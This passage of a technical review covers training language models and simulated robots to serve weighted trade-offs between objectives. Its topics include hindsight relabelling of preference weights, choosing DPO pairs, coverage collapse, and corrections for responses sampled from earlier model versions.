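$$\mathcal{L}_{YW} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta_w\, \text{sg}\!\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x, w^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x, w^+)}\right] - \beta_w \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x, w^-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x, w^-)}\right)$$

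The stop-gradient operator, sg, treats the first term as a constant during the update, so the loss can make $y$ less likely under $w^-$ but cannot directly make it more likely under $w^+$. Without the operator, the model would reinforce every response it wrote, good or bad, because this loss does not use the reward scores. Xie and colleagues include the operator to keep the model from overfitting to its own responses.

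The second loss comes from a lower bound on mutual information, which here measures how much a response reveals about the weighting that produced it. This loss mainly widens existing differences between the model's responses under the two weightings. If the two distributions of responses are the same, its updates roughly cancel on average, for the same reason as the gradient for MEAL's weight network. The DPO losses therefore have to establish which kind of response belongs with which weighting. They also dominate early in training. With the published settings, the second loss initially pushes on each response one-twentieth as hard as DPO does for a pair on which the objectives agree.

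Xie and colleagues tested MI-EPO on a safety task with Alpaca-7B and on an assistant task with Qwen3-8B. Each table cell gives MO-ODPO's result followed by MI-EPO's. The average weighted score uses the requested weights.

| Task | Hypervolume | Average weighted score | Reward dispersion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, two objectives | 1.54 → 2.70 | 0.82 → 1.01 | 0.62 → 0.29 |
| Assistant, two objectives | 1.68 → 1.98 | 0.64 → 0.68 | 0.57 → 0.52 |
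| Assistant, three objectives | 3.12 → 5.84 | 0.27 → 0.35 | 0.47 → 0.44 |

MI-EPO beat MO-ODPO on every measure. Hypervolume on the safety task rose by 75%, although the paper's text gives 68.8%. Dispersion fell by half on that task but only slightly on the assistant task, even in the three-objective setting, which had the largest rise in hypervolume. Less scattered responses therefore may not explain all of the improvement.

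The labelling rule may account for some of the difference. Xie and colleagues describe MI-EPO as equivalent to MO-ODPO when $\beta_w$ is zero, but MI-EPO still uses a weighted sum of losses in that case, whereas Gupta and colleagues' original MO-ODPO labels pairs by weighted reward. If the baseline followed the original, the comparison changed the labelling rule as well as $\beta_w$.

#### Requested weights or achieved trade-off

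MI-EPO assumes that the requested weights are right for the response, while hindsight relabelling allows that they may be wrong. Suppose the model writes C for a helpfulness weight of 0.8, and MI-EPO draws 0.1 as the contrasting weight. C is the best of the four responses at 0.1, but MI-EPO's second loss makes it less likely there, whereas relabelling would make it more likely.

MI-EPO's assumption holds on average when the model follows its weights reasonably well, the two weightings are far apart, and the prompt involves a real trade-off. It can fail when the weightings are close, even if the model follows its weights well. For example, B is the best response from 0.25 to 0.625, but if the model writes B at 0.4 and the contrasting weight is 0.5, the loss makes B less likely at 0.5, where it is also the best response. On the two-objective assistant task, Xie and colleagues drew weights uniformly,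 so about one in five contrasts would have had weights less than 0.1 apart.

Relabelling is better early in training, or whenever the weights have little effect on the model's responses, as long as the scores are reliable and the response beats alternatives to the same prompt at its new weights. HiR, which also contrasts two prompts for one response, checks which constraints the response met before rewriting the prompt. MI-EPO has no such check, but a trainer could add one by using the scores to decide which weights should be $w^+$. For example, A's lead over B grows with the helpfulness weight, so whichever of two settings has the higher helpfulness weight would be $w^+$ for A.

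### Choosing pairs from a pool

A trainer with many stored responses per prompt also has to decide which ones to pair. A common choice is to pair the highest-reward response with the lowest-reward one. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) found that this works less well as the number of responses per prompt grows.

Xiao and colleagues sampled 200 responses per prompt and kept the seven with rewards that were highest, lowest, and closest to $\mu$, $\mu \pm \sigma$ and $\mu \pm 2\sigma$, where $\mu$ is the mean reward and $\sigma$ the standard deviation. They trained four starting models on each of the 21 possible types of pair, producing 84 models. The best rejected response was usually the one at $\mu - 2\sigma$. With the response at $\mu + 2\sigma$ as the chosen one, it gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct a length-adjusted win rate of 48.18% on AlpacaEval 2, about three points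 above the highest–lowest pairing. Pairing $\mu + 2\sigma$ with $\mu + \sigma$ gave only 34.63%, so the difference in reward can also be too small. Highest–lowest pairs produced the lowest training loss, which Xiao and colleagues take as a possible sign of overfitting.

Their practical recipe uses the best response in the whole pool as the chosen response and the worst of five random responses as the rejected one. With 400 responses per prompt, this scored 49.1%, compared with 42.0% for pairing the highest- and lowest-reward responses. They describe the worst of five as a stand-in for $\mu - 2\sigma$, but if rewards are normally distributed, it averages only about $1.2\sigma$ below the mean. The recipe's success suggests that avoiding rejected responses with extremely low rewards matters more than hitting a precise reward level.

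With several objectives, the reward gap between two responses depends on how the objectives are weighted. A and B differ by 0.5 when only harmlessness counts, but by 0.02 at a helpfulness weight of 0.6. At that weight, B and D are a much clearer pair, with a gap of 0.20. Gaps also tend to be smaller at balanced weights, where a response's strength on one objective offsets its weakness on the other. The four responses' weighted scores span 0.6 at either extreme but only 0.2 at equal weights. A fixed minimum gap would therefore mostly remove pairs built at balanced weights. Dividing each gap by the standard deviation of the scores at that weighting would reduce this problem.

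#### Reward gap relative to other differences

A large reward gap is less useful if the responses also differ in many irrelevant ways. Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, measure this with the distance-calibrated reward margin:

$$\text{DCRM}(y^+, y^-) = \frac{\sigma(r_\Delta) - 0.5}{e_\Delta + p_\Delta + 1}$$

Here $r_\Delta$ is the reward gap, $e_\Delta$ is the number of token edits needed to turn one response into the other, and $p_\Delta$ is the difference between their log-probabilities under the reference model. Across the trained models, a dataset's average DCRM had a correlation of 0.59 with the gain on AlpacaEval, compared with 0.43 for the reward gap alone. Pairs from a single model generally had higher DCRM and gave better results than pairs that mixed two models.

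Their selection method, best-of-$N^2$, considers every pairing of the stored responses and keeps the one with the highest DCRM. It generates no new responses. These are the length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rates before and after reselection:

| Source of the responses | Training LLaMA-2-7B | Training LLaMA-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 22.36 → 22.41 | 22.80 → 24.77 |
| Mistral-7B | 15.49 → 17.42 | 19.43 → 21.73 |
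| Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B | 14.13 → 16.82 | 20.01 → 24.53 |

The last row overstates the benefit, because the original pairs used one response from each model while best-of-$N^2$ could choose among several. The gain was negligible when LLaMA-2 trained on its own responses, which Huang and Goyal suspect were already similar to one another. In that setting, choosing the most similar responses regardless of the reward gap cut the win rate to 14.81%.

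Adapting DCRM to preference weights would take little computation. If the reference model does not see the weights, the trainer could replace $r_\Delta$ with the gap in weighted reward and recompute only the numerator for each weighting. However, the distance terms could penalise useful pairs. A refusal and a detailed answer differ in almost every word, so DCRM would rank the pair low, even though the weights may be meant to control that difference. Both selection studies used a single reward and models without weights in the prompt, so neither shows which pairs best teach a model to change its behaviour with the weights.

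### When the pair was sampled under other weights

Recomputing a pair's label for new weights makes the label correct, but the responses may still be atypical of those weights. Suppose the model writes two refusals at a helpfulness weight of 0.1, and the trainer relabels them for 0.9. One refusal will probably score slightly higher and become the chosen response, even though the user at 0.9 wanted an answer and neither response contains one.

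The DPO loss does not necessarily make the chosen refusal more common. As *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (2026) explains, the margin between the two responses can also grow when both become less likely, as long as the rejected one falls further. The pair does not determine which other responses gain the lost probability. In an on-policy pair, the chosen response is at least one the model already writes with its current weights.

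Pairing responses written under different weights is more informative. If the model wrote A at 0.9 and C at 0.1, the trainer can use the pair at both weights, with A chosen at 0.9 and C at 0.1. MO-ODPO's individual pairs lack this contrast because the model writes both responses under the same weights. But two passes through the prompts produce four responses to each prompt, usually under two different weightings. Saving all four would give six possible pairs instead of two, though half the responses would come from an earlier version of the model.

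A trainer could also give less weight to pairs that are unlikely under the new prompt. Weighted preference optimisation, which the text-to-speech paper describes, adjusts each pair's influence according to the current model's probabilities. For relabelled pairs, the trainer would compute those probabilities with the new weights in the prompt. This would reduce the influence of the two refusals at 0.9. It would also reduce the influence of C at 0.1 if the model rarely writes cautious answers there, even though that is when the example is most useful for training.

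## How relabelling can narrow the trade-offs a model serves

Relabelling can do harm even when each new label suits its stored response, if most of the labels fall on the same few weightings of the objectives. Researchers have tested this most carefully with simulated robots, which balance objectives such as forward speed and energy use. The robots are much simpler than language models, but they take little compute to train, so researchers can change only the labels and repeat each run with many random seeds.

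### Why one stored step can train any weighting

The replay buffer in these tasks holds single steps, not whole responses. Each step records the robot's state $s$, its action $a$, the reward vector $r$, the next state $s'$ and usually the requested weights $w$. The steps train a value function $Q(s,a,w)$, which estimates the total reward vector the robot will collect if it takes action $a$ and then acts as well as it can for $w$. Each update moves the estimate towards

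$$y = r + \gamma\, Q(s', a', w)$$

where $a'$ is the action that currently looks best for $w$ in the next state, and $\gamma$, a number just below one, discounts later rewards.

Changing $w$ changes $a'$ and the estimate of what follows, but not $r$ or $s'$, which depend only on the action and the simulated physics. A step recorded when the weights favoured a robot's speed can therefore also train the value function to estimate that action's value when the weights favour saving energy. *A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation* (Yang, Sun and Narasimhan, 2019) left the weights out of the buffer and drew new ones at every update. In a task where the agent picked fruit for six nutrients, drawing more weights per update helped it find more of the best outcomes.

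In imitation learning, each response must be labelled with weights that suit it, because the model learns to copy the response under whatever weights it is labelled with. Any weights are valid labels for training a value function, but the choice still matters because the network's estimates will tend to be best at the weights it trains on most.

### Random weights

The simplest choice is to draw the new weights at random. Friedman and Fontaine (2018) did this in *Generalizing Across Multi-Objective Reward Functions in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, using a particle that had to reach a target quickly while using little fuel. They stored extra copies of each step with random weights and recomputed the weighted reward for each copy. Average performance was best with two extra copies per step, but it varied so much with the number of copies that the exact figure means little. They suggest that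 too many copies slow learning because nearly all the data then become off-policy.

Basaklar, Gumussoy and Ogras (2022), in *PD-MORL*, stored three extra copies of each step with random weights to even out weight coverage. A robot saving energy moves slowly and rarely falls, so its attempts last longer and add more steps to the buffer. Suppose slow attempts last 900 steps and fast ones 100, and the robot makes equally many of each. Weights that favour saving energy would then label 90% of the steps. Adding three copies of every step, with random weights split evenly between the two kinds, would lower that share to 60%.

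On four of five robot tasks, PD-MORL's single network had a larger hypervolume than two methods that train a separate policy for each trade-off. On a two-legged walker, its lead over the stronger of the two was 12%. How much relabelling contributed is unknown because the ablations removed other parts of the method.

PD-MORL normally runs ten processes in parallel, each collecting data for its own tenth of the weight range. When Basaklar and colleagues stopped dividing the range in an ablation, hypervolume fell by nearly half on the walker and by two-thirds on a one-legged hopper, but hardly changed on two other robots. This suggests that covering the weight range evenly can matter a great deal, although the ablation changed the weights under which the robots acted, not the labels attached afterwards.

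### Nearby and achieved weights in Hindsight Preference Replay

Random weights ignore what the robot was trying to do and what it did. Shianifar, Schukat and Mason (2025), in *Hindsight Preference Replay Improves Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, used both. They added relabelling to CAPQL, an algorithm that trains a preference-conditioned policy together with a value function and normally uses each step only under its requested weights. Their version works as follows:

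1. Draw weights $w$ for an attempt, let the robot act, and store every step with $w$.
2. Store up to four more copies of each step with nearby weights, drawn from a Dirichlet distribution centred on $w$.
3. When the attempt ends, add up its discounted rewards to get a total reward vector $G$. Pass $G$ through the softplus function, which hardly changes large positive numbers and turns negative ones into small positive ones, then rescale the result to sum to one. Store another copy of every step with these weights.
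4. Train on batches in which 30% to 70% of the steps have new labels.

For a request with equal weights, the nearby weights typically differ from those requested by about 0.07 at the narrowest setting and 0.15 at the widest. The third step uses the achieved trade-off as the label, which a trainer can blend with the requested weights.

Shianifar and colleagues say that careless relabelling can harm learning when the objectives conflict strongly, so they filter the labels for such tasks. One filter accepts new weights $\tilde{w}$ only if they point in roughly the same direction as $G$, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 or 0.8. The other accepts them only if $\tilde{w} \cdot G$ is at least $w \cdot G$ minus a margin of 0 or 0.1.

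These formulas can shift training away from an objective with negative rewards. Suppose an attempt earns 300 for speed and −50 for energy use. Softplus turns −50 into practically zero, so the achieved label puts all the weight on speed. If the request was 50/50, the attempt scores 125 at the requested weights. A copy with 60% of the weight on speed scores 160 and passes the second filter, but one with 40% scores 90 and fails. Unless a trainer rescales the rewards first, the achieved labels and the filter both favour speed, so most of the training in saving energy has to come from the steps that kept their requested weights.

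The method nonetheless did well overall when Shianifar and colleagues compared it with plain CAPQL on six robot tasks, using 300,000 training steps and five random seeds. Its hypervolume was higher than plain CAPQL's in five tasks, and its expected utility was higher in four. The largest gain was on a humanoid robot, where expected utility rose from 323 to 1,613 and hypervolume from 0.52 million to 9.63 million. On the half-cheetah, a two-dimensional running robot, plain CAPQL had the larger hypervolume and a similar expected utility. On the swimmer, the two methods performed almost equally.

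Where relabelling widened the front, it also tended to leave larger gaps between outcomes along it. Shianifar and colleagues suggest reducing or stopping relabelling near the end of training to fill those gaps. They report results only for the whole method, so the gains could come from the nearby weights, the achieved weights or both.

### Replacing requested weights with achieved ones

In *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (September 2026), Bonin, Strickland and Durand tested the achieved trade-off alone. They ran four algorithms on nine tasks, for 36 settings, and changed only the replay buffer. Most settings had 16 seeds and a few had 32.

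Cohen's $d$ measures the change in expected utility as the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation across seeds. Relabelling lowered expected utility in 19 settings, with a $d$ of −0.5 or worse and a confidence interval that excluded zero. It had no clear effect in 16 settings and raised expected utility in one. The worst result was −4.03, for the GPI-PD algorithm on the half-cheetah. The one improvement was +1.03, for the same algorithm on a four-legged ant.

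The effect depended on both the task and the algorithm. A hopper with three objectives did worse under all four algorithms, while the humanoid did not do worse under any. The half-cheetah did much worse under GPI-PD but only slightly worse under CAPQL.

#### The clipping fault

Those counts come from a corrected labelling rule. The usual rule sets negative rewards to zero, then divides each reward by the sum. A step that earns 2 for speed and −0.5 for energy becomes (2, 0), so its label puts all the weight on speed. On the four tasks with energy costs, 86% to 100% of the labels either put all the weight on one objective or weighted every objective equally.

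Bonin and colleagues instead rescaled each objective between its lowest and highest values before dividing. If speed rewards run from 0 to 4 and energy rewards from −1 to 0, the same step becomes (0.5, 0.5) and gets equal weights. Under CAPQL, this removed the harm on a two-objective ant, where $d$ rose from −1.41 to +0.04, and more than halved it on the swimmer and the half-cheetah. On the walker, $d$ was still −2.16. On a two-objective hopper, where clipping had rarely been a problem, the new rule did more harm (−3.48) than the old one (−2.01).

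Rescaling deals with negative rewards, but it still treats the balance of a step's scores as a set of weights. That balance now depends on the worst and best values the robot happened to produce.

#### Two measures of coverage

Bonin and colleagues attribute the remaining harm to a collapse in weight coverage. Early in training, a hopper falls over within a few dozen steps whatever weights it was given, so the trade-off it achieves is that of a short forward shuffle. If this trade-off replaces all the requested weights, the value function trains almost entirely on a small cluster of labels.

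They measured coverage in two ways. Effective coverage depends on the share of weights, $\rho_k$, at which each outcome $k$ is the best one available:

$$C = \exp\Big(-\sum_k \rho_k \ln \rho_k\Big)$$

It equals one if a single outcome is best everywhere, and it equals the number of outcomes if each is best over an equal share of the range.

Abandoned preference mass is the share of weights at which the relabelled model does clearly worse than the baseline, which uses no relabelling:

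$$\text{APM} = \frac{\big|\{w : U(w) < 0.9\, U_0(w)\}\big|}{|\{w\}|}$$

Here $U(w)$ is the highest weighted sum among the relabelled model's outcomes at $w$, $U_0(w)$ is the same quantity for the baseline, and the count is over an evenly spaced grid of weights.

The invented responses A, B and C show why the second measure is useful. If they are three behaviours of a baseline model, that model has an effective coverage of 2.95. A model that always gives B and one that always gives C both have an effective coverage of 1. But the model that always gives C abandons 59% of the weights (every helpfulness weight above about 0.41), while the one that always gives B abandons only 35%, because B is tolerable for most users.

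In the harmed settings, relabelling abandoned 69% of the weights on average. Across the 32 settings with usable fronts, abandoned preference mass correlated with $d$ at −0.73, so harm tended to be greater where relabelling abandoned a larger share of the weights. Effective coverage correlated with $d$ at only 0.40.

The first correlation arises partly because abandoned preference mass and expected utility are calculated from the same outcomes. Bonin and colleagues acknowledge this and base their causal argument on the training experiments. "Collapse" also poorly describes their most harmed CAPQL setting, the hopper with two objectives. The model abandoned 100% of the weights and got worse everywhere, but its outcomes stayed varied instead of concentrating in one corner. In three of the four settings where they compared performance weight by weight, however, the model maintained its performance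 near the achieved trade-off, while performance dropped steeply elsewhere.

Like hypervolume and expected utility, neither measure shows whether the model follows its weights.

#### Other explanations

Noisy labels seem to explain little of the loss. The reward from a single step is a poor measure of a robot's overall trade-off, but replacing it with the total reward over the rest of the attempt recovered only 7% of the loss on the two-objective hopper. The value function also fitted the relabelled steps better than the original ones in 34 of 36 settings, whereas noisy labels should have made the fit worse.

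Relabelling does more harm when an attempt ends as soon as the hopper falls. With this usual rule, $d$ was −2.86, compared with −0.51 without it. Leaving the original labels on attempts shorter than 200 steps recovered 61% of the loss. But early endings don't explain all the harm, because relabelling also severely harmed the swimmer and the half-cheetah under some algorithms, and their attempts never end early.

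Bonin and colleagues also varied how the buffer stored, grouped and deleted steps, and whether training favoured steps with large errors. None of these changes reproduced the harm, and neither did random relabelling, which had a $d$ of −0.15 on the hopper and +0.12 on the swimmer. The intervals around these estimates are too wide to rule out a modest effect, but they are far from the −3.48 that achieved labels caused on the same hopper. This supports the coverage explanation, because random labels match the robot's behaviour no better than achieved labels do but are spread over the whole range.

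#### How many labels it takes

On the two-objective hopper with CAPQL, Bonin and colleagues varied the chance that each step would get its achieved trade-off as a label:

| Share of steps relabelled | Effect on expected utility ($d$) |
|---|---|
| 25% | +0.15 |
| 50% | +0.02 |
| 75% | −0.49 |
| 100% | −3.48 |

Relabelling did harm only when achieved labels replaced most of the requested ones, and the harm was severe only when they replaced all of them. Keeping a minority of the requested labels was evidently enough to keep most of the range of trade-offs in training. This result comes from one algorithm on one task, so the share of labels that can safely be replaced could differ elsewhere.

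The main experiments seem to have replaced the original labels, because their result for this setting, −3.48, matches the last row of the table. The paper instead describes storing each relabelled copy alongside the original, as hindsight experience replay does. That would leave half the data with requested weights.

### Mixing requested and achieved weights

The repair that Bonin and colleagues propose is a weighted average:

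$$w_{\text{used}} = 0.75\, w_{\text{requested}} + 0.25\, w_{\text{achieved}}$$

If the robot was asked for 80% speed and achieved 30%, the label becomes 67.5%. If requests cover the whole range from 0 to 1 but the robot always achieves 0.9, full replacement would put every label at 0.9, while mixed labels would run from 0.225 to 0.975. The mixed labels cover three-quarters of the range, though no example trains the model directly on the lowest weights.

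Bonin and colleagues used the same mixing proportion, 0.25, in all 36 settings. By their criteria, mixing repaired 16 of the 19 harmed settings and left 15 of the 16 neutral ones unharmed. The neutral setting it harmed was GPI-PD on a task where a car has to climb a hill, with a $d$ of −0.66. In the harmed settings, the average abandoned preference mass fell from 69% to 6%. The exact proportion hardly mattered on the two-objective hopper, where any achieved share up to one-half recovered at least 94% of the loss.

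A filter that rejected new labels on steps with unusually large errors recovered only 62% of the loss on the half-cheetah and the swimmer, where mixing recovered 87% and 117%. The filter accepted 75% to 88% of the new labels and left the requested weights on the other steps, so those remaining weights may explain even its partial success.

In most of the settings that relabelling harmed, a successful repair only makes the robot do about as well as it would have done without relabelling. The clearest reason to relabel is GPI-PD on the ant, where $d$ was +1.03 with full replacement, +2.42 with a 25% achieved share and +4.46 with a 50% share. Mixing beat using either the requested or the achieved weights alone, so it did more than dilute a harmful label.

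### Why the two papers disagree

Both papers tested CAPQL on the same six robots:

| Task | Hindsight Preference Replay | Full replacement, effect on expected utility ($d$) |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper, two objectives | Wider front | −3.48 |
| Walker | Wider front | −2.16 |
| Half-cheetah | Smaller hypervolume, similar expected utility | −0.63 |
| Swimmer | No clear difference | −0.48 |
| Ant, two objectives | Wider front | +0.04 |
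| Humanoid | Much wider front and higher expected utility | +0.12 |

No experiment has compared the two methods directly, so any explanation of the difference is an inference. The most likely cause is the share of achieved labels. Hindsight Preference Replay keeps every requested label, and many of its new labels are close to the requested ones. If it adds two nearby copies per step and everything passes its filters, only a third of the relabelled steps carry the achieved trade-off. That is 10% to 23% of a training batch, a range in which Bonin and colleagues found no harm on the hopper.

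The label rules also differ. Shianifar and colleagues use the total reward of a whole attempt, while the default rule that Bonin and colleagues tested uses single steps. This difference probably matters less, because using the total reward over the rest of the attempt barely reduced the harm. The filters may help mainly by rejecting copies, which leaves a larger share of requested weights in the data. Without this effect, the filters would favour labels that lean towards speed on tasks with an energy cost.

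These differences could explain why Hindsight Preference Replay did little harm, but not why it helped. On the two-objective hopper, Bonin and colleagues found no benefit from random labels or from mixing. Shianifar and colleagues trained for twice as many steps, which may have given relabelling time to help. They also used five seeds, while Bonin and colleagues used 32 for this setting. Five seeds are enough to show a fivefold gain on the humanoid but leave more doubt about smaller differences. A fair test would change only the labels in Shianifar and colleagues' method, replacing the achieved ones with the same number of random ones.

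### What may carry over to language models

Nobody has shown that relabelling causes coverage to collapse in a language model. But MAESTRO, a method Lee and colleagues introduced in October 2026, provides good evidence that the weights a language model trains on affect which trade-offs it serves well. MAESTRO chooses these weights during training.

MAESTRO treats training as a contest between the model and the distribution of weights:

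$$\max_\theta\, \min_\alpha\; \mathbb{E}_{w \sim \text{Dir}(\alpha)}\big[J_w(\pi_\theta)\big]$$

Here $J_w$ is the model's average weighted score at $w$, and $\alpha$ controls where the Dirichlet distribution puts its weights. The distribution starts uniform. In each iteration, the model writes eight responses under weights drawn from it, and the algorithm uses their scores to estimate $g_i$, how the average score would change if $\alpha_i$ rose. It then multiplies each $\alpha_i$ by $e^{-\eta g_i}$, where $\eta$ is a step size, which moves the distribution towards weights with low scores. The weights for the next training responses come from the new distribution. The update uses each reward's approximate rank among the eight responses, so that an objective with numerically large rewards doesn't dominate the choice of weights.

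Lee and colleagues give a simple argument against relying on an average over a fixed distribution. Suppose a hard part of the weight range gets 10% of the training weights. A change that lowers the score there by 0.1 and raises it by 0.1 everywhere else increases the average by 0.08, so training would favour it. Relabelling could unintentionally have the same effect, because clustered labels shrink the share that goes to the rest of the range.

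They trained Llama-2-7B with MAESTRO and compared it with several other methods. The closest rival overall was Bone Soups, which merges models trained on different mixtures of the rewards. Each cell gives the result for Bone Soups followed by the one for MAESTRO, averaged over five seeds:

| Objectives | Hypervolume | Score at the worst-served weights |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness and helpfulness | 9.48 → 10.59 | 0.41 → 0.76 |
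| Humour and helpfulness | 6.98 → 8.87 | 0.67 → 1.08 |
| Summary quality and faithfulness | 1.47 → 1.48 | −0.18 → −0.28 |

Bone Soups differs from MAESTRO in much more than its training weights. The comparison with the three fixed distributions is more direct evidence, because only the training weights changed. MAESTRO matched or beat all three on both pairs of assistant objectives, with a modest advantage for harmlessness and helpfulness and a larger one for humour and helpfulness.

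MAESTRO targets low scores, but a low score does not always mean the model needs more training. With responses A, B and C, the best achievable weighted sum reaches its minimum of 0.64 at a helpfulness weight of 0.625. The distribution would shift towards that weight even if the model could no longer improve there.

A narrow front after relabelling would not prove that relabelling had narrowed it. In the summarisation task, the two reward models ranked pairs of responses almost independently, so there was little trade-off to learn. When Lee and colleagues replaced the summary-quality reward model, MAESTRO gave nearly the same responses at every weighting, and even separate models trained for each weighting differed only slightly.

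How far the robot results apply probably depends on the training method. Stored DPO pairs allow much the same freedom in relabelling as a value function, so random weights would easily keep coverage wide, although some pairs would contain no response that suits the weights. With imitation, each label has to fit its response, so the labels can cover only the trade-offs the model already produces. In MEAL's ablation, weights derived from scores did worse than random ones. A loss of coverage could explain this result, but the ablation did not measure coverage.

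Achieved labels would cluster most if the model's responses hardly changed with the requested weights. For example, when Lee and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B with their own version of MO-ODPO, its outcomes stayed bunched together even after several passes through the data. Relabelling such responses by their achieved trade-offs would give them nearly the same weights, no matter how much the requested weights varied.

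A language model may, however, handle gaps in the weightings of objectives it was trained on better than a small control network does. Lee and colleagues took a model trained to balance harmlessness with helpfulness and, changing only the prompt, prompted it to balance humour with helpfulness. It covered most of the front between humour and helpfulness, though it had never been trained to balance them. Swapping the training and test pairs gave similar results. The range was four to five times as wide as the same prompts produced in the model before this training.

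A trainer could check for coverage collapse in a language model by relabelling different shares of the data and comparing the results at each weighting, but the 90% threshold in abandoned preference mass would need to change because reward-model scores have no fixed zero. Adding a constant to every score would change which weightings count as abandoned. Dividing the drop in score by the baseline's standard deviation across seeds at the same weighting would avoid this problem.

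## Responses from earlier versions of the model

A stored response can be out of date even if its label is right. Its text and reward vector stay the same, but the current model may write it much more or less often than the earlier model did. Reinforcement learning compares each response's reward with the model's average reward, which depends on these frequencies.

In the hunting example, a refusal scores 0.74 and the list of animals 0.50 when harmlessness has 80% of the weight. Suppose an early version of the model refused 60% of the time at that weighting, and the current version refuses 20% of the time. The average score is then 0.644 for the early version and 0.548 for the current one. A trainer who treats the old responses as if the current model wrote them would judge a new answer scoring 0.60 to be below average, although it scores higher than what the current model usually writes.

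### The importance ratio

The standard correction gives each old response a weight based on how much its probability has changed. The average of any quantity $f$ over the current model's responses is

$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, f(y) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)\, \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)}\, f(y)$$

The right-hand side is an average over the old model's responses, each multiplied by the importance ratio $\rho(y) = \pi_\theta(y \mid x) / \pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)$. In the example, the ratio is 0.2/0.6, or one third, for a refusal and 0.8/0.4, or 2, for the list. The weighted average is $0.6 \times \tfrac{1}{3} \times 0.74 + 0.4 \times 2 \times 0.50 = 0.548$, which is correct.

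The difficulty is that a language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so the ratio for a whole response is a product:

$$\rho(y) = \prod_{t=1}^{|y|} \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

If every token in a 200-token response becomes 1% more likely, the ratio of the response's new probability to its old one is $1.01^{200}$, or about 7.3, and if every token becomes 1% less likely, it is about 0.13. For a 1,000-token response, the same 1% rise gives about 21,000. A few responses can therefore dominate an average weighted by this ratio. If the logarithm of each token's ratio varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.1, then 100 stored responses of 200 tokens carry about as much information as 14 fresh ones.

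### What clipping leaves out

PPO and related algorithms avoid the product by using a separate ratio for each token and clipping it, as HiR's objective does. With limits of 0.8 and 1.2, a token stops contributing to the update once its ratio rises above 1.2 if the response scored better than expected, or falls below 0.8 if it scored worse. This keeps old data from pushing the model ever further in the same direction.

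Clipping each token's ratio separately is more stable than the full correction but biased. Clipping removes the tokens on which the model has already moved furthest in the intended direction, so the remaining tokens are not representative. Separate ratios also ignore how much more or less likely the model has become to reach each point in the response. If every token in a 200-token response becomes 1% more likely, each ratio is 1.01, well inside the clipping limits, but the whole response is about 7.3 times as likely as before.

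### Why DPO needs no ratio

DPO learns from comparisons between responses and does not estimate an average over the current model's responses. Whether response B beats response D at given weights does not depend on which model wrote them. If the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model and the policy can fit every comparison, any set of pairs that covers all the responses leads to the same best policy.

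Real sets of pairs cover only a tiny part of the possible responses. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, derive the policy that minimises the DPO loss when chosen and rejected responses come independently from two distributions, $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$:

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

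DPO favours responses that appear more often as chosen than as rejected. If a response appears in no pair, the data provide no evidence of how often it would be chosen or rejected. Suppose the stored pairs contain only A and C, which tie at equal weights. B would beat both at those weights, but the model can't learn this from pairs that don't include B.

Pan and colleagues also state a theorem that one step of DPO leaves the probability of an uncovered response unchanged. This is too strong for a real language model, because the probabilities of its responses depend on shared parameters and sum to one. An uncovered response can become more or less likely, but none of the comparisons determines which.

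### Rejecting what the model no longer writes

Preference pairs from earlier versions of the model often contain a rejected response that training has already made unlikely. Lowering its probability further has little benefit and can move a surprising amount of probability to other responses. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (Mouiche and Bahi, 2026) studies this problem, known as the squeezing effect.

The cause lies in how a model turns scores for possible next tokens into probabilities. Lowering the log-probability of one token reduces its score and raises every other token's score in proportion to that token's current probability. Take a point in the rejected response after it has diverged from the chosen one, so that only the downward push applies. The invented numbers below show the effect of one unusually large step:

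| Next token | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely | 0.700 | 0.799 |
| Second | 0.200 | 0.139 |
| Third | 0.099 | 0.062 |
| Rejected | 0.001 | 0.0002 |

The rejected token already had almost no probability, so the most likely token's gain of 0.10 came mainly from two tokens outside the pair. Because the model uses the same parameters for every response, the change can also affect other responses.

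DPO gives a pair less weight as the margin between its two responses grows, but the weight falls slowly. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a margin of 14 log units still leaves about 40% of the initial weight. Mouiche and Bahi trained Pythia-410M, a small language model, on human comparisons of helpful and harmless answers. The margin grew by 14.45 log units, but the log-probability of the chosen responses fell by 11.90, which makes them roughly 150,000 times less likely. The log-probability of unrelated responses fell by 27.55.

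Their remedy multiplies the rejected response's term in the DPO loss by a gate:

$$g = \sigma\big(50\,(s - 0.10)\big)$$

Here $s$ is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the response's tokens. The gate is 0.99 when $s$ is 0.20, 0.50 when $s$ is 0.10 and 0.02 when $s$ is 0.02, so DPO acts strongly only on responses that the model might still generate. With this gate, the margin grew by 8.48, the chosen responses rose by 1.17, and unrelated ones fell by only 1.42. Cal-DPO, an existing method that ties the margin to a fixed target, did nearly as well without a gate. Its chosen responses rose by 1.03 and unrelated ones fell by 3.02. The pairs came from a fixed dataset, so the experiment tests unlikely rejected responses in general, and its results apply to old responses only by extension.

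### Reweighting pairs with WPO

Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *WPO*, reduce the influence of a whole pair when the current model would be unlikely to write it. Their method, weighted preference optimization, starts from an imagined procedure. The current model keeps writing pairs of responses, and the trainer keeps only those that match a labelled pair in the store. Each stored pair would then turn up in proportion to $\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)\,\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)$, so the trainer can skip the sampling and weight the DPO loss instead:

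$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{WPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\,w(x,y^+)\; w(x,y^-)\; \log \sigma(m)\,\big]$$

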